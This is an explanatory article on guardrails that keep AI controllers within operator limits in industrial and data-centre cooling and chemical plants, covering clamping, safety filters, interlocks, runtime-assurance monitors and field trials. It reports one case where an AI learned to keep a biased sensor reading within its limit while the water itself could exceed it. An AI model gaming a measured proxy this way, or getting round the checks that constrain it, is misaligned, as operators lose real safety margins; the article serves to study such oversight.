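# Guardrails that keep AI within operator-set limits in control systems

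## Operator-set limits and how they are enforced

AI programs now recommend changes to cooling plants, chemical columns, aircraft and power grids, and some make the changes directly. Operators normally set limits on this equipment, such as a minimum and maximum water temperature or a minimum height above the ground. Guardrails are the software, interfaces and procedures that keep an AI's changes inside those limits, or that make the AI justify a change before it takes effect.

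Engineers use the term operational technology (OT) for hardware and software that monitors or changes physical processes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) includes building automation and transport systems in this category, along with factory controls.

### The control loop and where AI enters it

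Most OT runs as a feedback loop. In a plant that cools a building with chilled water, for example, a sensor measures the water temperature. A controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the target value that the operators have entered. The controller is commonly a programmable logic controller (PLC), a local industrial computer with fixed and tested logic. If the water is too warm, the controller sends a command to an actuator such as a valve or a compressor motor. The water cools, the sensor takes a new reading, and the loop repeats for as long as the plant runs.

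In advisory mode, an AI program stays outside this loop. It reads the plant's data and suggests a new setpoint, and a person decides whether to enter it. In closed-loop mode, the AI's commands take effect without a person approving each one. In the milder version, the AI writes setpoints and the PLC still runs the valves and motors, so the AI's commands reach the machinery only through the PLC's tested logic. In the more direct version, the AI replaces the controller and drives the actuators itself.

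Spacecraft have similar layers of control, from mission planning through waypoints down to thrust. In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) argue that a guardrail's effectiveness depends on which layer it can reach. A guardrail that works on waypoints tends to intervene unnecessarily and has little direct control over lower-level quantities such as torque. The paper describes an orbital test of a neural-network controller but leaves the performance of its guardrails to later work, so this is design reasoning without test results to support it. The same reasoning seems to apply to plants, where a check on setpoints does not directly limit how fast a valve closes.

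### The measures, weakest first

The simplest guardrail is a written instruction. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, and its operators can include in its instructions a limit such as keeping the water between 6 and 12 °C. This can improve the AI's ordinary behaviour, but nothing outside the model enforces the limit, so if the model misreads or disregards it, a command that breaks the limit is still sent.

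Requiring a person to approve the AI's proposed commands adds a separate check, but it stops a bad command only if the person notices the error. That takes time and some knowledge of the plant that does not come from the AI. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) counts human beings among the components that nobody can verify. Its example is a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. The pump has to be safe whatever the patient presses, so its safety cannot depend on the patient's judgement. A plant operator is much better placed to judge than a patient in pain, but approval still relies on one component that cannot be verified to check another.

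A range limit replaces any value outside the permitted band with the nearest permitted value. Engineers call this clamping, and for a band of 6 to 12 °C the rule is max(6, min(12, request)). A rate limit caps how far the value may move in one step. Both are action limits, which bound what the AI may command, and they hold however badly the AI performs because neither depends on its reasons. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), distinguishes clamping from safety. In its terms, clamping makes a command admissible, meaning that the actuators can carry it out, whereas safety is a property of the system's physical condition and how that condition develops.

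A safety filter uses the measured condition of the plant to predict where a proposed command would lead, then passes, changes or replaces the command. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the filter's first goal is to keep the system within its constraints, and its second is to stay as close as that allows to the command the main controller proposed. Some filters compute the smallest sufficient correction. Others switch to a fallback, which is a simpler, trusted controller or manoeuvre. This kind is easier to build but rougher in use, because abrupt switching can wear out actuators. Both kinds still work when the AI is wrong, but they depend on the filter's own model of the plant, and Hobbs and colleagues say that a significant gap between that model and reality voids the guarantee.

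An interlock is fixed logic that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a stated condition holds, so it needs no such model. In a lift, for example, interlocks keep the doors closed while the car is moving and stop the car from moving while the doors are open. An interlock works the same way whether a command comes from an AI, a person or a wiring fault. Its weakness is that it covers only the conditions somebody thought of beforehand.

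The last measure is the safety instrumented system, which brings the plant to a safe state whatever the normal controller does. It has its own sensors, logic and shut-off devices, so it can work even if the AI and the controller beneath it have both failed. Canadian nuclear regulation requires this complete separation, which *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* presents as a way to avoid complexity rather than manage it. But the safe state is often an expensive shutdown, so operators have good reason to keep the weaker measures that act before it.

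Most of these measures are meant to keep the AI within a bound. Approval can also require the AI to justify an action by stating what it expects to happen, which readings it relied on, and why the change is worth making. A bound works without an explanation, but it allows every command within the limits, including foolish ones. Requiring reasons may catch those commands, but the AI may also give a fluent, confident answer based on a false picture of the plant.

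*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) formally states this last point, that a model giving an action a high probability does not imply that anyone should authorise it. It proposes recording, for each decision, the proposed action, the estimated condition of the system, the active limits, the supporting evidence and the outcome, which can be to authorise, modify, block, fall back or escalate to a person. The evidence is something an independent check can inspect, such as the health of a sensor. The AI's own account of its reasons would not be enough. The paper is a literature review with a proposal, so it does not measure how well such records work. Its author is the founder and chief executive of a company, STATE16.

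### An invented example: chilled water and a computer room

In this hypothetical example, a plant sends chilled water to a computer room. Its operators allow a setpoint of 6 to 12 °C and a change of at most 0.5 °C per five-minute step. At 14:00 the setpoint is 7 °C, and an AI in closed-loop mode requests 10 °C to save electricity.

The range limit does not change the request, since 10 °C lies between 6 and 12 °C. The rate limit reduces it to 7.5 °C for the first step and allows another half degree at each later step, so the setpoint reaches 10 °C on the sixth step, at 14:25. The range limit would have reduced a request for 14 °C to 12 °C, which the setpoint would have reached on the tenth step.

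Suppose the computers in the room give off 85 kW of heat, and the cooling coil removes 5 kW for every degree the room air is warmer than the water. Removing all 85 kW takes a difference of 17 degrees, so the room settles at 24 °C with water at 7 °C and at 27 °C with water at 10 °C. The operators want the room to be at most 26 °C. The water reaches its setpoint at once, but the room closes only about 15 per cent of the remaining gap to its settling temperature every five minutes.

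| Time | AI's request | Setpoint passed | Room at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 10 °C | 7.5 °C | 24.0 °C |
| 14:05 | 10 °C | 8.0 °C | 24.1 °C |
| 14:10 | 10 °C | 8.5 °C | 24.2 °C |
| 14:15 | 10 °C | 9.0 °C | 24.4 °C |
| 14:20 | 10 °C | 9.5 °C | 24.7 °C |
| 14:25 | 10 °C | 10.0 °C | 24.9 °C |
| 14:47 | no change | 10.0 °C | 26.0 °C |
| Later | no change | 10.0 °C | settles at 27.0 °C |

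The room overheats even though every command was within the operators' limits. When the last change goes through, the room is still more than a degree below its maximum temperature, and it passes that maximum about 22 minutes later without any new command. The operators cared about the air temperature but had set limits only on the water. They had no state limit, which is a bound on the physical condition itself. Commands affect that condition after a delay.

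A slower rate limit would only have delayed the room reaching 27 °C. A narrower range would have helped for a while, because any setpoint up to 9 °C keeps the room within bounds when the computers give off 85 kW of heat. But if they work harder and give off 100 kW, the room needs water at 6 °C. At 105 kW no permitted setpoint is cold enough, so the room overheats even if the AI does nothing.

Nor is it enough to watch the room thermometer and react at 26 °C, because the rate limit applies to the rescue as well. Stepping back from 10 °C by half a degree every five minutes leaves the room above its limit for nearly a quarter of an hour. To avoid any breach, the retreat has to begin at about 25.9 °C. Just above that figure the room still satisfies its limit and is already certain to break it. (Operators could exempt the rescue from the rate limit, and then the room would begin to cool straight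 away.)

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. They use the term constraint set for all the states that satisfy the limit now. The safe set is the smaller group of states from which the controller can keep satisfying it. To enforce a state limit, a guardrail has to keep the plant in the safe set, which means acting while the plant is still within the limit.

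### Simplex and runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a monitor and a fallback controller supervise an unverified controller during operation. The usual starting point is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture as switching between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one. According to slides on Sha's article, the high-assurance subsystem gives up performance for stability and simplicity.

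*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex as a way to upgrade industrial software while it runs. In one of the paper's anecdotes, a research department finds new setpoints that improve a plant's yield, but the plant never adopts them because the technician who wrote the PLC programs has left and the last attempt to modify the code brought the whole process down.

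The standard protection in critical systems was to run the same software on several computers and go by the majority. This does not protect against design errors, because identical copies share them. Voting also makes upgrades awkward. With three computers, the two old ones outvote a single upgraded one, but once two are upgraded, any bug in the new version has the majority. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) raises the same objection about shared errors for learned components, where they are common.

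Sha and his colleagues instead let the controllers differ, so the new software can behave in its own way as long as the plant stays out of "mishap states", which bring damage or injury. Hazardous states lie between mishap states and normal operational states, and the width of this hazardous zone is the safety margin.

Sha's 2008 paper uses sorting to explain how a simple program can supervise a complicated one. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a small verified routine checks that the result is in order. If it is not, or if time runs out, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead. Physical control often allows no such check, because nobody can tell in advance whether a command is the right one. Sha instead checks the state that the command would produce. If a simple controller could still stabilise the plant from that state, the command goes through, whether or not it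 is the right one. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

With a fallback that steps the setpoint back to 7 °C, the monitor in the invented computer room would have let the AI reach 10 °C and stay there for nearly twenty minutes before intervening at about 25.9 °C. The AI might well then request 10 °C again, so designers also have to decide whether control returns to the AI as soon as the danger has passed or only once a separate release condition is met, such as an operator's consent.

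Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal controller runs sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while a second controller uses the older 747's control laws, which had been in use for more than 25 years. On Sha's reading, the normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the second controller can handle. The example involves no AI, but the same reasoning applies whether the complex part is a neural network, conventional software or a human being.

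Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied this arrangement to neural networks. The AI ran under Linux in one isolated part of a computer. Sensing, actuation, the monitor and the fallback ran in another, so the AI could not control the motors directly. Either a bad output or a late one could trigger the fallback. They tested the system on a small rover and a Furuta pendulum, a laboratory device that balances a rod on a rotating arm. They report that the fallback prevented faults arising from the learned component, but warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. The 1995 team had given a rougher demonstration, inviting audiences to put bugs into software that was balancing a pendulum, and reported that control never got worse. Both results are encouraging for the mechanism, but they come from the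 developers' own tests on small machines and are little evidence of how it would perform in a refinery.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the purpose of guardrails as restricting the learned controller's authority, not verifying the controller itself. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) points out that much of the remaining difficulty lies in the rule for switching to the fallback. A lax rule switches too late for the fallback to recover, while an overcautious one intervenes when there is no real danger (a "nuisance activation") and wastes much of what the AI could have contributed.

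### What every guardrail depends on

A guardrail needs a correct limit, accurate measurements, enforcement that the AI cannot change, and a fallback that works. If any one of these fails, the guardrail can fail even when the other three work.

The limit in the computer room had a sensible value but applied to the wrong quantity. Limits can also conflict. An aircraft that climbs to clear the ground may enter a no-fly zone, so somebody has to decide beforehand which limit it may break. In their spacecraft paper, Hobbs and colleagues separate hard constraints, which the system must never break, from soft ones, which it may break when it has no other choice. Only the operators can decide which of their limits are hard and which are soft.

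Or illustrates the role of measurements with a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. It covers 0.3 metres before it reacts and 0.45 metres while braking, and a margin of 0.2 metres brings the stopping distance to 0.95 metres. A hidden pallet leaves only 0.8 metres of clearance that the robot can count on. If the map is out of date and shows an open aisle, a filter can calculate correctly and still pass the command. Hobbs and colleagues recommend monitors that look for missing signals and for readings outside a reasonable range. These will find a dead sensor but would miss a room thermometer stuck at a believable 24 °C.

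The AI must not be able to change or bypass the mechanism that enforces its limits. Sha asks for proof that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time. In the 1995 design, the safety unit handled all the new software's communication with the rest of the system so it could lock that software in a safe state. If an AI agent's access rights let it edit the table where the PLC stores the limits, or if it can reach the valve by a second network route, the limit is again only a written instruction. Isolation on a shared computer, as in the experiments by Nesti and colleagues, is no more reliable than the hypervisor, the software that divides the machine.

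A fallback requires a safe condition for the plant to go to and enough time to get there. A ground vehicle can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its fallback may be to fly in a circle that is known to be clear. The fallback must also suit the plant's current condition, since a broken part can change how everything else responds. For example, if the pump has failed, returning the setpoint to 7 °C will not cool the computer room.

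## Google's cooling AI and the limits set by its operators

In 2016, an AI program began recommending cooling settings for Google's data centres. By 2018 it was changing the settings directly, within limits that the operators had set.

### From recommendations to direct control

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe the advisory version, which Google developed with its AI laboratory, DeepMind. They trained neural networks on records from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, pump speeds and setpoints. One group predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the program could check whether a recommendation would take the building past its operating limits.

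Evans and Gao report that the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40 per cent in a working data centre. This reduced PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1, by 15 per cent, which would lower a PUE of 1.20, for example, to 1.17. They describe the 40 per cent cut as consistent in one place and as an upper figure in another, and their graph covers a single day of testing. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the result the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such savings figures are not always comparable and may be of little use to operators assessing their own sites.

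In this version, people vetted and carried out each recommendation. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned new practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But they found that implementing the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. In VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018), Google operator Dan Fuenffinger says that automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes.

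The operators had been the safeguard, approving each action, and they asked for closed-loop mode because of the workload. Once the AI controlled the cooling directly, software had to replace their check.

### One five-minute cycle

The 2018 program runs in Google's cloud, away from the data centre it controls. Every five minutes it collects readings from thousands of sensors. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The program discards low-confidence options from the billions of possible actions. From the rest, it looks for those that would use the least energy while meeting safety constraints the operators defined.

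The program then sends its choice to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against a separate set of constraints before carrying it out. Five minutes later a new snapshot includes whatever effect the action has had so far, and the program chooses again.

Gamble and Gao do not publish either list of constraints, so it is unclear how many were action limits and how many were state limits. They also do not explain what the local system does with an instruction that fails its check.

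### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms and describe most of them in a single line each. They seldom name the failure that a mechanism guards against, but it is usually easy to infer.

Two of the eight guardrails screen an action before it reaches the equipment. Uncertainty estimation removes actions whose effects the program cannot predict with confidence. This helps when the weather or the load is unlike anything in the training data, because predictions are then more likely to be wrong. It does not remove an action when the program is confident in a wrong prediction.

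Two-layer verification checks the AI's instructions against the operators' limits twice in each cycle, once in the cloud and once on the site's own control system. The cloud check stops actions that would save energy but break a limit. The local check can still stop a bad instruction if the cloud software has a fault or the message gets corrupted in transit. It also lets a site apply limits that the cloud program lacks. Because this check runs locally, the operators keep control of the limits even if the AI malfunctions. Neither check can enforce a limit that the operators left out of both lists.

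While the system runs, continuous monitoring looks for violations of the safety constraints. These can happen even after every instruction has passed its checks, for instance because a pump fails or the day turns out hotter than the program predicted. Constant communication between the cloud and the plant presumably guards against a lost connection, which could leave the AI calculating from old readings or the plant holding its last instruction for hours.

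The other four mechanisms handle the switch away from AI control. If the system violates a constraint, automatic failover puts it in a neutral state. Smooth transfer prevents the switch from causing a sudden change in the plant. Conventional rules and heuristics serve as the fallback controller, so the building still has cooling when the AI is off. A person can also override the AI at any time, including for problems that no constraint covers.

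Gamble and Gao describe failover as happening after a violation, which would have been too late to prevent a breach in the hypothetical computer room. Google's operators could still protect the servers by setting the constraints well short of harmful temperatures, but the published account does not give the margins.

### Results and the price of a narrower range

Over nine months, the AI's energy savings for a given amount of cooling grew from 12 per cent to about 30 per cent, compared with the data centres' historical performance. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to an increase in training data from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The AI also found methods that surprised the operators, such as saving energy by using winter weather to make the water colder than usual.

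The company reported these figures itself, and they compare performance with the past rather than with the old controllers running under the same conditions. Changes in weather, load or equipment could account for some of the gain. The 30 per cent also cannot be compared directly with the 40 per cent from 2016, which came from a different test and a different measure.

Google confined the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller energy savings in return for safety and reliability. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Gamble and Gao do not estimate how much more energy a wider range would have saved.

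In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) simulated the cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, using a model they had validated against a year of operating records. The best settings for water flow and temperature saved 30.1 per cent of the energy with no limit on how fast the equipment could change, and 27.8 per cent with rate limits, so the limits reduced the saving by less than a tenth. This is a simulation of one cooling system, and a narrower permitted range could well reduce the saving more than a rate limit does.

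In their 2018 account, Gamble and Gao describe the system as operating safely and dependably, but they give no count of violations, failovers or human overrides. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the local check ever rejected an instruction or how often the plant went back to its old rules.

A separate Google project from the same period gives its limits in full. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, controlled the fans and water valves that cool a server floor, choosing new values every 30 seconds. They built the limits into the calculation itself:

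next value = max(lowest, min(highest, current value + D × tanh(z)))

Here z is a number the optimiser can choose freely, and D is the largest change allowed in one step. Since tanh(z) always lies between −1 and 1, no choice of z can move a fan by more than D, and the max and min clamp the result, so the optimiser cannot produce a command outside these action limits. Temperature and air pressure, however, are only targets in the calculation, with a growing penalty for missing them.

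The limits mattered most while the controller was learning. For three hours it varied the fans and valves at random, within a range that past operation had shown to be safe, to learn how the floor responded. The resulting controller kept temperatures and pressures close to their targets most of the time. The paper also reports that it was more efficient than the existing controllers.

### Live trials in two commercial facilities

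*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides the detail that the 2018 account leaves out. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of its actions how best to reach a goal, in this case using less energy. The core algorithm resembled the one in Google's data centres, but the new plants had several chillers to coordinate and a cooling demand that changed with the number of people in the buildings. The researchers work for DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, which supplied the building management systems.

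One trial took place at a university, where a single chiller plant cools several buildings. The other was in a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial ran for three months in a season between warm and cool weather. The AI alternated daily with the baseline, Trane's rule-based controller. The analysis left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load.

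The AI saved about 9 per cent of the energy at the university and 13 per cent at the mixed-use building, if the paper lists the savings in the same order as the sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) matches them the same way. These results are much better evidence than a comparison with past performance, and the baseline was fairly demanding because engineers had tuned the old rules before the trials began. Savings shrank in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment had little capacity to spare. The survey describes the work as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout, which seems right because the trials lasted three months at each site.

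#### How the program represented the limits

Every five minutes the program could adjust 12 settings, including water temperatures, flows and the number of pumps running. It had to stay within 59 action limits on these settings and 24 state limits on sensor readings. At one site, for example, the temperature setpoint for each chiller's water had to be between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C).

The program generated up to 100,000 candidate actions, all of which satisfied the action constraints. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use of each candidate and the highest or lowest value that each constrained reading would reach over the next 15 minutes. Where a reading had an upper limit, a candidate survived only if

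average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

where the spread is the standard deviation. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45 °F and the networks predict a peak of 44.2 °F on average. With a spread of 0.5 the sum is 44.7 and the candidate survives, but with a spread of 1.0 it is 45.2 and the program discards it. The more the networks disagree, the further the program stays from the limit.

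The program usually chose the remaining action with the best predicted energy use, after penalizing actions for which the networks' predictions differed. About 5 per cent of the time, it instead tried a promising action with a less certain prediction to learn from the result. The building management system ran its own safety checks and could modify the action before passing it to the equipment.

Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the AI would meet the constraints on actions, but they could guarantee the constraints on readings only if the networks' predictions were correct. The team used the same networks to choose actions and check their safety, so one error could affect both. In an early version, the networks predicted the same temperature for every candidate action, so they could not separate safe actions from unsafe ones. They had been trained on records from the old controller,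 which had nearly always done the same thing in the same conditions. The team found the fault by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. To correct it, they chose the networks' inputs more carefully and trained only on data from the AI's own periods of control, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

#### Handing control back

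The old rules ran each plant by default, and the AI took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. Either company could also turn the AI off, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand.

Like the 2018 account, the paper does not report how often this happened, but it does compare how often each controller kept the sensor readings within their limits. The AI did so most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Both controllers sometimes broke the building managers' constraints, so the claim that the AI saved energy while respecting them needs some qualification. Luo and colleagues say some of the limits were too tight and they worked with Trane to correct them.

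#### What needed manual work

Facility managers had trouble writing down the limits. They could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every constraint in mathematical form. Some constraints contradicted each other, which left the AI with no permitted action. Others forbade things the old controller did routinely. The team found these problems by investigating why the AI had produced no action and by comparing its decisions with the old controller's. They then relaxed the constraints with Trane's help.

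To protect the machines, a chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours. Before turning one off, the AI therefore needed a forecast that the others would be enough for that long, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. So the engineers wrote fixed rules for how many chillers to run and left the other decisions to the AI.

Sensors caused problems at every stage. Some gave impossible values or readings that jumped suddenly, some were stuck on one reading, and some used different units from the constraints that applied to them. Automatic checks caught many of these faults during live control. People found other faults only by watching the program closely or by investigating why it had lost control of the plant.

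Luo and colleagues count one of the AI's responses to bad sensors as a success. A chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the main thermometer in the supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The AI learned to request 47 °F from the chiller, which brought the main reading to 45 °F. This saved energy safely if the main thermometer was correct. But if it read 2 °F too low, the water was really at 47 °F, and the AI had learned to keep the reading within the limit while the water exceeded it.

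The team could not determine how much each correction contributed, because that required running different versions side by side for long periods and the trials were too short.

### Field evidence since 2022

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot, begun in 2021 at one of the company's data centre regions, in which an AI directly sets how much air the supply fans deliver. Meta reports that the system saved an average of 20 per cent in fan energy and 4 per cent in water while keeping temperatures within their specified range. These figures also come from the company itself, which does not explain how it calculated the savings. Meta was extending the system to other data centres. It trained the AI in a physics simulator to avoid risky experiments on live equipment, but it describes no separate check on the AI's commands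 during operation.

The most detailed recent field results come from Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. During 2024 they ran an AI for more than 2,000 hours in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China, which hosted a large video-sharing website. They report efficiency gains of 14 to 21 per cent over conventional controllers and no violations of safety or operating limits. Global Data Solutions, a data centre company, part-funded the work and employs several of the authors.

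The data centre's operator widened the AI's authority in stages. At first the AI could control only four of the cooling units in each room, while conventional controllers ran the others. After successful tests it controlled six units, and eventually all ten or eleven. Staging limits the damage from a bad policy because the units outside the AI's control can keep cooling the room.

The AI's temperature limit was a penalty applied during training, proportional to ln(1 + exp(T − 25)), where T is the cold-aisle temperature in °C and 25 °C is the threshold. The logarithm is about 0.007 at 20 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 5 at 30 °C, so the AI learned to avoid warm air. But the AI balanced this penalty against energy use, and the penalty did not block any command. The system sent its commands directly to the cooling units, and the paper describes no independent check on them.

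The controller averaged each command with the four before it to make control smoother. This in effect also limited the rate of change. Fan speeds and valve openings run from 0 to 100 per cent, so the average can change by at most 20 percentage points from one step to the next.

Whether a penalty is enough seems to depend heavily on the learning method. On a small test rig with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22 °C, Zhan and colleagues ran their AI and several alternatives for six hours at each of three load levels. Their AI never exceeded the limit. Two other learned controllers saved energy but let the air get too warm, which Zhan and colleagues call unacceptable. In a production room, an external filter or a fallback controller would have had to catch those failures.

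The headline savings also apply only to the units that blow cold air into the server rooms, not to the chillers and cooling towers. In the room with the 21 per cent gain, the units' average power fell from about 24 kW to just under 20 kW, while the servers drew more than 550 kW. That result came from comparing 24 hours of full AI control in November with days of conventional control in May. Two consecutive 14-day runs in the other room are better evidence of stability, but the AI controlled only four units in those runs.

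*LC-Opt* (2025), a simulation benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes a more cautious route into live operation. After simulation and hardware tests, the AI would run in "shadow mode", receiving live readings and calculating commands that the system records but does not carry out. Operators could compare these commands with the existing controller's before giving the AI supervised control of a less critical part of the plant. Shadow mode lets operators find bad commands without risk to the plant, but it cannot show how the plant would have responded to them.

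Field evidence of this quality is still scarce. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, finds that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms' sophistication. It also reports that learned controllers have performed worse in the field when conditions changed, and that simplified assumptions about load inflate simulated savings.

Little of this evidence concerns the Google system as it is now. *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, a current Google page about its data centres, gives an average PUE of 1.09 across all sites for 2025 but does not mention AI control of cooling. PUE also depends on the buildings, equipment and climate, so that figure cannot show whether the 2018 system is still running or whether Google ever widened its operating range.

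## A learned controller on a chemical distillation column

In early 2022, a Japanese chemical plant used an AI to operate two valves on a distillation column, a task that conventional controllers had failed at. The AI programs in Google's data centres, by contrast, replaced conventional controllers that could already do the job. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, and the plant's owner, the materials company JSR, jointly reported that the AI controlled the column for 35 consecutive days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February (Yokogawa, 2022). JSR's synthetic rubber business became ENEOS Materials that April, and the new company later adopted the AI for regular use.

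### What the column does and why it was hard to automate

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. Heat at the bottom turns part of the mixture into vapour, which rises and meets liquid flowing down. The substance with the lower boiling point collects towards the top, and the rest towards the bottom. When the boiling points are close together, a small disturbance can leave the product impure.

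Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an account of the project that includes interviews with plant staff, identifies the product as butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and the site as the Yokkaichi plant. The column ran on waste heat and steam. The operators wanted to use as much waste heat as possible because steam costs money, but they also had to keep the column's liquid level steady and the butadiene pure. Rain or snow could disrupt all of this by suddenly changing the air temperature.

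The plant had tried two standard methods. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control adjusts a valve based on the gap between a reading and its setpoint. Advanced process control (APC) uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond, and passes setpoints to the PID loops. According to Yokogawa and JSR, PID control works poorly when several disturbances happen at once, and APC works poorly when there is rapid vaporisation or a large change in the raw material. Operators therefore chose the valve openings themselves. Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan recalls in a Chemical Processing podcast, *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), that they had to make an adjustment every 10 to 15 minutes.

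The AI took over this manual work in closed-loop mode. It chose the valve openings directly, with no PID loop between its decisions and the valves. The written accounts do not identify the two valves further.

### How the controller learned

The AI uses an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018 from an earlier algorithm for robots. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which rewards and penalties during training shape a policy. Here, the policy is the rule that turns sensor readings into valve openings. Yokogawa says about 30 learning trials are enough. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, a 2024 survey, notes that reinforcement learning does most of its computing before the controller is deployed, so the finished policy needs little computing power in the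 plant.

The two technical papers that Yokogawa and JSR cite, from 2018 and 2020, apply the method to a simulated plant making vinyl acetate, a different chemical. Yokogawa also ran a physical experiment in 2019 that controlled the water level in three connected tanks. The public evidence for the butadiene column is mainly statements by the companies and their staff.

### The safeguards in order

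Yokogawa built a simulator of the column from the plant's design information and trained the AI in it, which kept the AI's early mistakes away from the real equipment. The companies name the simulation software, which comes from a Yokogawa subsidiary, but they do not report how closely the simulator matched the column. The AI could learn a bad habit from an error in the simulator, and tests in the same simulator would not reveal it.

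As the next safeguard, the two companies compared the AI's behaviour with the plant's past operating records, including how it would have responded when problems occurred. They then gave it live readings and checked whether its control was stable, the product would meet its specification, and veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. According to the staff account, before the AI received direct control, operators also typed its proposed valve openings into the control system themselves. This advisory mode tested the AI on the real column while a person could still refuse each action.

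Both companies describe this review, with enough detail about the operators' part in it to count as documented. The results are undocumented, since the companies do not report how many proposals the operators rejected, how long the manual stage lasted, or what the companies changed because of the review.

Limits on valve movement are much harder to confirm. The text of the joint statement gives no minimum or maximum opening and no maximum rate of change. Industrial control systems commonly offer such limits, so the column may well have had them. Gopalakrishnan says the technology has "guardrails" and that the AI cannot cross its boundaries, but the mechanism he describes is a penalty that grows as the AI moves away from the desired outcome. Like the temperature penalty Zhan and colleagues used in training, this does not block any command. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning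 for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints a major challenge for this kind of control.

The staff say the AI keeps the liquid level within 5 per cent of its target, and they would like to reduce this to about 2 per cent. This figure describes how well the AI controls the level. It would be an enforced state limit only if something else acted when the level left that range, and the staff do not describe any such mechanism.

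The last safeguard was the plant's existing protection. The AI worked through CENTUM VP, Yokogawa's plant-wide control system, which kept its interlocks and could work with separate emergency shut-off devices. There is little doubt that this equipment existed, since the plant had it before the AI arrived. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* says that in such projects the plant's technical team checks that the AI connects correctly to the safety and alarm systems. Readers cannot tell which conditions would have triggered an interlock on this column, or whether any did.

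Yokogawa and JSR also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Plant staff say they could stop it and return to normal operation, which for these two valves meant an experienced person adjusting them by hand. This fallback was sound in 2022, when the operators had been doing the job every day. It could become less reliable as operators get less practice and the most experienced ones retire, which ENEOS Materials gives as a reason for wanting the AI.

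The staff account also says that operators phoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The joint statement says that "basically, no human intervention was required". It also lists "explainable operation" among the AI's benefits, but these operators evidently could not tell from the valve movements whether something was wrong. Their calls suggest that they were watching closely, but also that some of them did not feel free to stop the AI without asking, which could waste valuable minutes in an emergency.

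### Regular use and the 40 per cent saving

The column restarted after a scheduled maintenance shutdown, and the AI continued to control it for most of the following year. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials then announced the AI's official adoption on 30 March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). They report stable control through winter and summer, with outdoor temperatures varying by about 40 °C, and say "no problems were observed". The column used 40 per cent less steam under the AI than under manual control.

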